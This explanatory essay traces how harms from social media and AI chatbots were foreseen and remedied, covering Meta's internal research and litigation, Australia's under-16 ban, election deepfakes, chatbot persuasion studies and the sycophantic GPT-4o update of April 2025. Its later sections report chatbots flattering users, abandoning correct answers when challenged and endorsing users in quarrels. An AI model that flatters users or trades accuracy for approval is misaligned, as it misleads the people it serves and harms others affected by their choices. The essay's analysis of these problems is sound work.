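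These corrections were fair, and a teenager's own view of what made her unhappy is weak evidence of the cause. But Facebook made them only after the leak. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg had told a congressional committee that research showed social apps could benefit mental health, without mentioning the less favourable findings.

The company had also tested a remedy, Project Daisy, which it introduced in November 2019. The project made the number of likes on a post less visible, because many teenagers worried about how many they got. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, notes that internal documents also presented the project as a way to improve the company's reputation. According to the *Journal*, employees told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they had seen no change in overall well-being. The company made hidden likes an option in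 2021 anyway. The discussion paper counts 70 recommendations in the internal studies.

### Project Mercury

More documents became public in November 2025. American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies had obtained internal records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Their filing described a study called Project Mercury. Morris writes in *Allegations against Meta* that the study began in 2019 and was meant to explore how Meta's apps affected polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social contact.

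In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta then cancelled the rest of the study and did not publish the result. The passages quoted in news reports don't give the size of the effect, and they concern Facebook users in general, not teenagers specifically.

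The school districts argue that Meta found causal evidence of harm and buried it. Firstpost quotes an employee who wrote, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison", followed by an unhappy face. According to Legal Reader, the districts also allege that Meta "lied to Congress about what it knew". The explanation inside the company was that bad press about Facebook had tainted the study's answers. HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reports that Meta publicly replied that it had stopped the study because the methods were flawed.

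Meta's objection has some merit, because participants may have expected to feel better without Facebook, as in the independent experiments. But Meta could have checked for this in the later stages, for instance by asking participants beforehand what they expected.

The result was also not new, since Allcott and colleagues had already found much the same. Meta therefore withheld confirmation of an earlier finding, though confirmation from the product's maker would have carried unusual weight. The oil industry had similarly shelved Harold Johnston's work on smog. On the scale of foresight, Mercury is evidence that Meta knew something and did not disclose it, although what it knew was suggestive and far from certain.

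### Suing over the design

Because of Section 230, a girl who developed an eating disorder after seeing thousands of posts about dieting can't hold Instagram liable for those posts. So lawyers argued that the product itself was defective, because it had an endless feed, videos that played automatically and notifications that arrived at night. Meta had designed those features, and they worked the same way whatever people posted.

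A federal appeals court had accepted similar reasoning in 2021. Snapchat had a filter that showed the user's speed, and the parents of two boys who died in a crash at more than 100 miles per hour argued that the filter had encouraged reckless driving. The judges ruled that this claim was about how Snap had designed its app, so Section 230 did not apply.

Judges disagreed about how far the argument extends to feeds. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases in Los Angeles, ruled in 2023 that the apps did not fit the traditional law on defective products, but that users could sue the companies for designing them negligently. That year Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, considered each feature separately. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but held that Section 230 protected the endless feed and the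 lack of default time limits, because changing these would mean publishing fewer posts.

The main objection to the theory is that design and content can't really be separated, because nobody would scroll for hours through posts they found dull. But a weak car door also injures people only in a crash, and courts have long held carmakers responsible for the door even if somebody else caused the crash.

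### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

The first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as Kaley or KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. The jury found against the other two defendants, Meta and YouTube, on 25 March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

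The jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). During the five-week trial, the companies' lawyers repeatedly objected that the questions were straying from design into content.

Under California law, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be the only cause. The verdict is therefore compatible with Kaley having had other serious problems. It is also compatible with research that finds small average effects, because one person can suffer much more than the average. The verdict does not show how many other young people the apps have harmed. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That may well be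 true, but the jurors did not have to decide whether it was.

In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too. The appeal judges' decision about features such as infinite scroll could affect thousands of similar lawsuits.

Other plaintiffs have settled or withdrawn. A settlement may compensate the plaintiff, but it leaves the legal theory untested. Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026) reports that a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta in July, days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had all settled. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with another teenager in October, during the trial.

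In New Mexico's separate lawsuit against Meta, a jury set a penalty of $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict. In August a judge found that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million and change its apps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal both decisions.

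### The settlement of 26 August 2026

States brought the largest case. Nearly every state attorney general had joined an investigation of social media companies that began in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. On 18 August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in Oakland. The trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

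Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, sorts the states' accusations into three groups:

- Meta had deceived the public about the risks of its platforms.
- It had used features that induce compulsive use in minors.
- It had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

The internal research mattered most for the first accusation. To prove deception, the states needed to show that what Meta told people differed from what it knew. They could do that without establishing how much depression Instagram had caused, the question on which the science is weakest.

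On 25 August, Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, testified and denied hiding safety information from the public. The two sides settled the next day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and Zuckerberg never took the stand. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, after a hearing in which she pressed the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

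The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), Texas announced its own deal for more than $1 billion, which is why some reports give a total of $18 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not take part.

Part of the money and some of the limits depend on what TikTok and YouTube do. Meta (2026) gives these terms for users under 18:

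| | Meta's terms now | If TikTok and YouTube join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram together | 1 hour on each app |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| How long these two limits last | 5 years | 10 years |
| Meta's total payment, over 10 years | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Only a parent can switch off the daily limit, and direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Meta must also hide like counts by default, mute most notifications during school hours and show teenagers a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers can choose a feed without personalised recommendations and turn off autoplay, and parents can make either setting the default. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years, and a new research foundation will receive data from users who consent. Most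 of the other terms last ten years.

The judgment gave Meta six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The deadline falls around the end of February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the changes work.

### Doubts about the settlement

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payment "peanuts". Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Spread over ten years, $12.7 billion comes to about $1.3 billion a year, or a little over two days of revenue. The payment is in effect a bill for past harm. Unlike a tax on harm, it doesn't rise or fall with the harm that Meta's apps do in future, so any change in the product has to come from the new rules or the threat of more lawsuits.

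Some of the settlement's rules have more evidence behind them than others. The time limit is promising, because a similar tool worked for the adults in *Digital Addiction*. A newest-first feed also reduced use in the 2020 election experiments, but participants could not choose their feed. Under the settlement, teenagers get the non-personalised feed only if they ask for it or a parent requires it. Most drivers ignored seat belts for years, which suggests that few teenagers will ask. Meta's own test of hiding likes found no improvement in overall well-being.

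The one-hour limit would apply to each app separately, so a teenager who spends an hour on Facebook and an hour on Instagram could continue to do so. It would mainly help those who use one app heavily.

All of this depends on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Some teenagers will give a false birthday or open another account, so Meta has agreed to improve the software that estimates users' ages. Better age checks make the limits harder to evade, but they also threaten the privacy and anonymity of adults, as Calvert notes. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes a further objection, that some of the terms would violate the US Constitution if a law or a court had imposed them. A company can volunteer for restrictions on speech that the government could not order. The states also obtained default time limits even though Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that injured users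 could not sue over the lack of them.

Meta argues that the limits will work only if its rivals adopt them, because teenagers who run out of time on one app will switch to another. The argument is reasonable, even though it is convenient for Meta.

Meta is pursuing this in an unusual way, however. The states receive the last $5.3 billion of Meta's money only if TikTok and YouTube each pay about $5.3 billion and limit teenagers' use. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors.

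About a month later, TikTok settled with Alabama on terms that partly copied Meta's wording. The company will pay the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle too. Alabama's officials therefore have a financial reason to want other states to accept TikTok's terms, even if those terms are inadequate.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since December 2025, Australian law has required services including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Companies that systematically fail to do so face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum. Children and their parents face no penalty.

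The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published its first results in July 2026. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the shares of under-16s as follows:

| | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

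The number of children with social media accounts fell by about a fifth, but the number using social media fell by only about a twentieth. If all the account holders used social media, the share of children using it without an account rose from about 34 to 39 percent. This shift could be a partial success, because a feed that can't identify the viewer has less information for choosing what to show. It could also make things worse, because protections such as time limits for teenagers depend on an account.

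*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, so there is no sign yet that they have switched from social media to chatbots.

Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia got similar results. They surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and again three months after it took effect. More than 85 percent of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, often one that only required them to state their age. Between 15 and 19 percent had used a fake account, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

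Daily use stayed level among children aged 12 and 13 and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, but it rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. If use would otherwise have risen at every age, the ban had somewhat more effect than comparing use before and after it suggests. This is weak evidence because the study had so few participants.

The eSafety Commissioner blames the platforms for failing to check ages effectively and has been investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. One child can have several accounts and open new ones, so this is not the number of children affected.

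The government defends the ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, as iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports. Many teenagers break drinking laws too, but few people think those laws are useless. The comparison holds only if the ban reduces harm as well as use. The first results cover only three months, and the Newcastle researchers think the full effects may take years to appear. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are already moving towards similar laws.

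## AI-generated falsehoods and chatbots that flatter their users

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI warned that people might use its new program to spread falsehoods on a large scale. Similar warnings came before the American elections of 2020 and 2024. Far fewer people worried about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interest, although researchers had described the problem by 2021. AI-made falsehoods have so far done less damage to elections than many forecasters expected, while sycophancy appeared in a product that 500 million people were using every week.

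### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write new text one word at a time. It learned from 8 million web pages. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote reasonable text about half the time, but it sometimes described fires burning underwater.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warns that its new language model might be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people online, and automate abusive or fake posts, spam and phishing. The company therefore withheld the full model and published one less than a tenth of the size. From May it released larger versions in stages, so that people could study each one before the next came out. It also considered how soon other groups would build something similar, since withholding a model achieves little once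 others have their own.

The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model called GROVER and also kept its large versions private at first, as OpenAI noted in a six-month review. The EFF, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. The group objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up.

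When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version, so OpenAI saw little extra risk in releasing it.

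The delay may have helped, but GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected more misuse as models became more coherent. The little apparent misuse during those nine months was therefore weak evidence about later models.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

By January 2024, anyone could use cheap tools to produce fluent text, realistic pictures and copies of a person's voice. That month the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and warned that AI was making it worse. Soon afterwards, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, a street magician in New Orleans said he made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined the person behind the calls $6 million.

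The calls stood out partly because nobody repeated them. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined every use of AI that *Wired* had recorded in the year's elections worldwide. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a copy of his own voice to read out messages he had typed, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution.

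Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make the content in each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a photo editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. In one collection of false claims about the US election, "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing or actors, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. One cheap fake slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words.

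Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People look for claims that match what they already believe and care little about their quality, so making fakes easier to produce does not lead more people to believe them. This fits the evidence from Twitter that a small minority of voters saw most of the fake news.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different explanation for why AI-generated falsehoods caused little disruption in 2024. It found that influencers and political consultants usually made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deceiving people could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. If so, the lack of disruption depended partly on penalties and social disapproval, and could end if either weakened.

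The count of 78 includes only cases that somebody noticed, and people may be less likely to notice thousands of ordinary comments written by a language model than a fake video of a president. The evidence is therefore good that deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, but weaker on covert AI-written text. The count also leaves out other harms that Kapoor and Narayanan take seriously, such as fake sexual images of real people and politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as AI.

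The warnings may have prevented some of the damage by changing people's behaviour, an effect of predictions that Merton described. Google and OpenAI, for example, restricted what their chatbots would say about the US election. But deceivers could make nearly equivalent fakes without AI, so these precautions probably explain only a little of why the damage was smaller than predicted.

### Chatbots and political opinions

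Someone who makes a fake video still has to get people to watch it. A chatbot can reach people more easily, because they come to it with questions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far conversations with AI models can change people's minds. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Most then spent an average of nine minutes discussing an issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Everyone, including a control group that had no persuasive conversation, then rated the statements again.

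| Model or setting | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 |
| Estimate for the most persuasive combination of methods | 15.9 |
| Same estimate, for people who disagreed at first | 26.5 |

Talking to AI models shifted people's opinions by a large amount for such short conversations. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Talking to a model also shifted opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

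Personal information made AI only about 0.4 points more persuasive, although many people had feared that it would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, but this made the models less accurate. The share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

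Few people outside an experiment will spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot that is trying to change their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be the main limit on the danger. Developers have since replaced the models tested with more capable ones. In the experiments, using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, so today's models are probably somewhat more persuasive under the same conditions.

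Chatbots can also mislead voters by accident. Kapoor and Narayanan note that chatbots often answer election questions incorrectly, and that people rely on them too much because nobody makes these limits clear. Late in the 2024 US campaign, Google and OpenAI had restricted their chatbots' answers about elections, but their competitor Perplexity kept answering and said its product was highly accurate.

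In 2019 OpenAI had worried about propagandists using its models. These errors need no propagandist, since they come from ordinary products answering sincere questions.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

Developers usually build a chatbot in several steps:

1. They train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text.
2. They train it on examples of good answers, so that it responds like an assistant.
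3. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
4. A second program, called a preference model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
5. The chatbot writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the last two steps can turn that slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56 times out of 100. The preference model learns to score it higher by the logarithm of 56/44, or about 0.24. In a common form of training, the odds that the chatbot agrees then change like this:

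new odds = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

The number β controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot used to agree half the time and β is 0.1, the odds that it agrees rise from 1 to 1 to about 11 to 1, so it now agrees about 92 percent of the time.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but the arithmetic above shows how much an effect of that size can matter.

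"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave a poem or an argument more praise when the user claimed to have written it. When a user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. An early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

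People also prefer truthful answers, other things being equal, and training magnifies that preference. When Sharma and colleagues trained a model harder to score well with Anthropic's preference model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that user approval is only part of the cause of chatbot flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated inappropriate agreement from agreement with a user who is right. In three sets of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. Adding a profile of the user just before the question had a clearer effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Features that let a chatbot remember its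 user may therefore make flattery worse.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each step of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it, and preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. This shifts some of the responsibility from users' tastes to the example answers that developers choose. But these are small research models, not commercial products that learn from the ratings of millions of users, so they are a limited guide to what happened at OpenAI in 2025.

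### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

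OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cause. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up and penalised it for those they gave a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

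Before the launch, OpenAI had the following information:

- Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not mention sycophancy.
- Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it.
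- Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch checks.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call". A trial that measures whether people like a chatbot will not reveal that it is flattering them, because people like flattery. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged changes to its feed by how people reacted to posts. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and may block a launch because of testers' concerns, even when the metrics are good.

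### What researchers had already published

Sharma and colleagues credit the basic idea to a 2021 essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who suggested that training on human judgements could produce answers that appeal to people but are wrong. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that models tended to repeat users' political and philosophical views back to them. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues connected the behaviour to preference data and published tests that anyone could run, including on OpenAI's models.

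The warnings therefore identified the mechanism, rested on evidence and were available to the people who could act. On the scale of foresight, the April update was a harm its makers could have found but did not look for. It was also, to a lesser extent, a case of warnings overruled, because OpenAI overrode its uneasy testers. There is no sign that the company concealed anything, since it published a detailed explanation within a week of withdrawing the update. But that is the company's own account, and lawsuits have sometimes changed what was known about older cases.

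The effects of sycophancy on people's lives were harder to predict than sycophancy itself. The early studies mostly treated it as a threat to accuracy. OpenAI says that as recently as a year before the update, it saw people use ChatGPT much less for deeply personal advice, where flattery can do more damage than in a quiz.

### Loneliness, dependence and quarrels

OpenAI did study some of these consequences. A month before the update, researchers from the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week trial with 981 adults, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked each person to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned people to nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and had personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice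 of topic.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for how they felt at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way around. They averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the study is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

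The random assignment gives better evidence about the effects of design, which were small. For the same amount of use, people who talked by voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than people who could choose any topic, but also slightly less dependent. Even these comparisons need some caution, because people assigned to use voice also talked for longer, and adjusting for time can distort the result.

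Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people are better or worse off without one. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but the season could explain both changes. OpenAI still handled the trial better than Meta handled Project Mercury, because it helped publish findings that did not make its product look good.

The effects of flattery are clearer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

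In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a separate experiment, telling people whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to these judgements, so a warning label on AI advice probably wouldn't help much.

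The experiments measured what people intended just after a conversation, not what they did later. If people act on those intentions, some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never gets an apology. The harm from sycophancy would then be partly an externality, which gives the user even less reason to notice it.

### Who pays for the flattery

A thumbs-up plays much the same role for a chatbot as a like does for a social media feed, and it is just as poor a measure of whether the advice was good. Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts that other people have written, a chatbot can write exactly what a particular user would like to hear.

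Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it. How much a company gains from sycophancy depends partly on how it makes its money. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee brings in no extra revenue by chatting longer, and the extra computing costs the company money. Subscriptions therefore give a company less reason to maximise the time people spend chatting. They still give it a reason to please people, since a subscriber who dislikes honest criticism can cancel.

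Advertising gives chatbot companies the same reason social media companies have to maximise the time users spend on their products. OpenAI already shows ads to some ChatGPT users, as Belli points out, and people tell chatbots things that social media companies could only infer from clicks. Flattery would also be harder for outsiders to detect than a hostile feed. Researchers can study a social media ranking system by collecting what it shows people, but only the user and the company can see a private conversation.

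Many people use chatbots for work, where flattery leads to mistakes. A programmer whose assistant praises faulty code will soon discover the faults. Chatbot companies therefore have a commercial reason to limit sycophancy that is stronger than any reason social media companies had to limit angry posts. That reason is much weaker for personal advice, because a user may never learn that the advice was bad.

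### Protections for teenagers

Teenagers often use chatbots for company as well as homework. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, more than 70 percent of American teenagers had used AI for companionship, and half did so regularly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people.

On 18 August 2026, the day four states went to trial against Meta, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI was then facing several lawsuits over young people who were harmed or died, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The teen version blocks romantic and sexual conversations and restricts content about suicide and self-harm. It must not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. OpenAI designed it to guide students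 towards homework answers instead of simply giving them.

Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and get alerts in some dangerous situations. The parent and teenager must both agree to the link, but OpenAI says the teen version should be safe without it (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026).

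Protections for teenagers came sooner on chatbots than on social media. Broadband Breakfast's *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026) notes that OpenAI introduced teen accounts about four years after launching ChatGPT, while Meta introduced them on Instagram in 2024, 12 years after buying it. OpenAI's delay was still long enough for a student to go through most of secondary school using the adult version of ChatGPT.

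The new rules mainly address emotional attachment and dangerous content. A chatbot that never claims to have feelings can still tell a teenager that a bad decision was a good one. The rules also apply only to users whom OpenAI identifies as teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that the company automatically moves people to the teen version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The software relies on clues such as the kinds of questions people ask, and OpenAI does not verify anyone's age, so a 15-year-old who claims to be an adult and writes like one may still get the adult version.

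## How much was foreseen in each case, and how long a remedy took

Chatbots are too new for anyone to know how long their harms will take to remedy, but several harms from older technologies have gone from a first warning to a rule that reduced them. Here, a warning counts as serious if it identifies the mechanism and reaches people who could act. Evidence counts as solid if it is a measurement that a fair-minded sceptic would accept. A rule counts as effective if it makes companies change the product and the harm then falls.

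| Harm | Foresight | First serious warning | Solid evidence | First effective rule | Who bore the cost | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes | Warnings overruled | 1913 | 1913 | 1966 | Pedestrians at first, later mostly occupants | No |
| Lead in gasoline | Makers did not look, and overruled warnings | 1922 | 1965 | 1973 | Everyone near traffic, especially children | Blood levels fall, but lost IQ and lead in soil remain |
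| Smog | Nobody could have known before about 1950, then warnings overruled | 1950 | 1952 | 1964 (California) | City residents | Mostly |
| Carbon dioxide | Scientists underestimated it, then warnings overruled | 1965 | 1995 | 2010 (revoked 2026) | People everywhere, including later generations | Not for centuries |
| Congestion | Planners could have known | 1938 | 2011 | Charges in a few cities | Other drivers | Yes, quickly |
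| False information online | Builders expected it, but did not foresee who would pay for it | 1995 | 2018 | None in the United States | Readers and the people falsely accused | Partly |
| Social media's hold on attention | Makers did not look, then kept some findings private | 1999 | 2020 | Too early to tell | Users, especially teenagers | Partly |

Some of these dates are debatable. Clair Patterson published his estimate of how far lead had contaminated the air in 1965, but Herbert Needleman's study of children's teeth appeared only in 1979, six years after the EPA's rule. For carbon dioxide, 1995 is when the United Nations' climate panel concluded that humans were discernibly influencing the climate. The 1999 warning about persuasive design predated Facebook, so it could not describe feeds.

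| Harm | Years from warning to evidence | Years from evidence to rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes | 0 | 53 | 53 |
| Lead in gasoline | 43 | 8 | 51 |
| Carbon dioxide | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Smog | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| False information online | 23 | 8 so far | 31 so far |
| Social media's hold on attention | 21 | 6 so far | 27 so far |

In the four cases that produced an effective rule, about half of the combined delay (88 of 163 years) came after the evidence was solid. Adding up such different cases is crude, and dating the evidence on lead to 1979 would reduce the 88 years to 80, which is still about half.

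Real ignorance does not explain all of the harm from leaded gasoline. William Mansfield Clark gave the first warning in a letter he wrote before the fuel went on sale. The government never carried out the long-term research on lead that its own committee requested in 1926. The Americans who lost the most IQ were born between 1966 and 1970, just after Patterson's paper. Real ignorance explains more of the harm from early smog in Los Angeles, where people suffered for about seven years before anyone had good reason to blame cars.

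### Why some remedies came sooner

Smog got the fastest response because it stung voters' eyes, the county had its own pollution agency, and the state's car market was too large for carmakers to ignore. Lead had none of these advantages. Andrews points out that courts typically need evidence of harm before they act, and that legislatures usually take up an issue only after it has headlines and organised advocates. A loss of three IQ points in one child does not provide that evidence or attract that attention.

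Crashes made headlines from the start, but rules for the car itself still took 53 years. Rules for pedestrians, a response to the same deaths, took only 12, from the court ruling of 1913 to the Los Angeles traffic code of 1925. The motor industry wanted the pedestrian rules and helped to write them, while rules for cars would have applied to the industry itself.

A long delay also does more damage when the harm accumulates. Waiting a year to deal with congestion means drivers lose time in traffic for another year, but waiting a year to deal with lead or carbon dioxide also adds to the amount that stays in the soil or the air.

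Whether it is fair to blame officials for all of this depends partly on how reliable predictions about technology usually were. Several researchers have checked how many old forecasts came true.

### Early forecasts about the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, led one of the most thorough of these studies and published it as *Forecasting the Telephone* in 1983. His team collected predictions made about the telephone between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War, then compared them with what happened.

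People foresaw many of the telephone's effects. A history of the telephone by Elon University summarises forecasts that Pool recorded, including that the telephone would help families and firms move out of cities, take business from the post office, help doctors and fire services, and weaken the art of writing. Most of these look reasonable now, but other forecasts were badly wrong. John Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, thought a world telephone system would require a common language and join everyone "into one brotherhood". Some journalists and reformers expected telephones to defeat crime, though neither the system's developers nor experts on policing predicted this.

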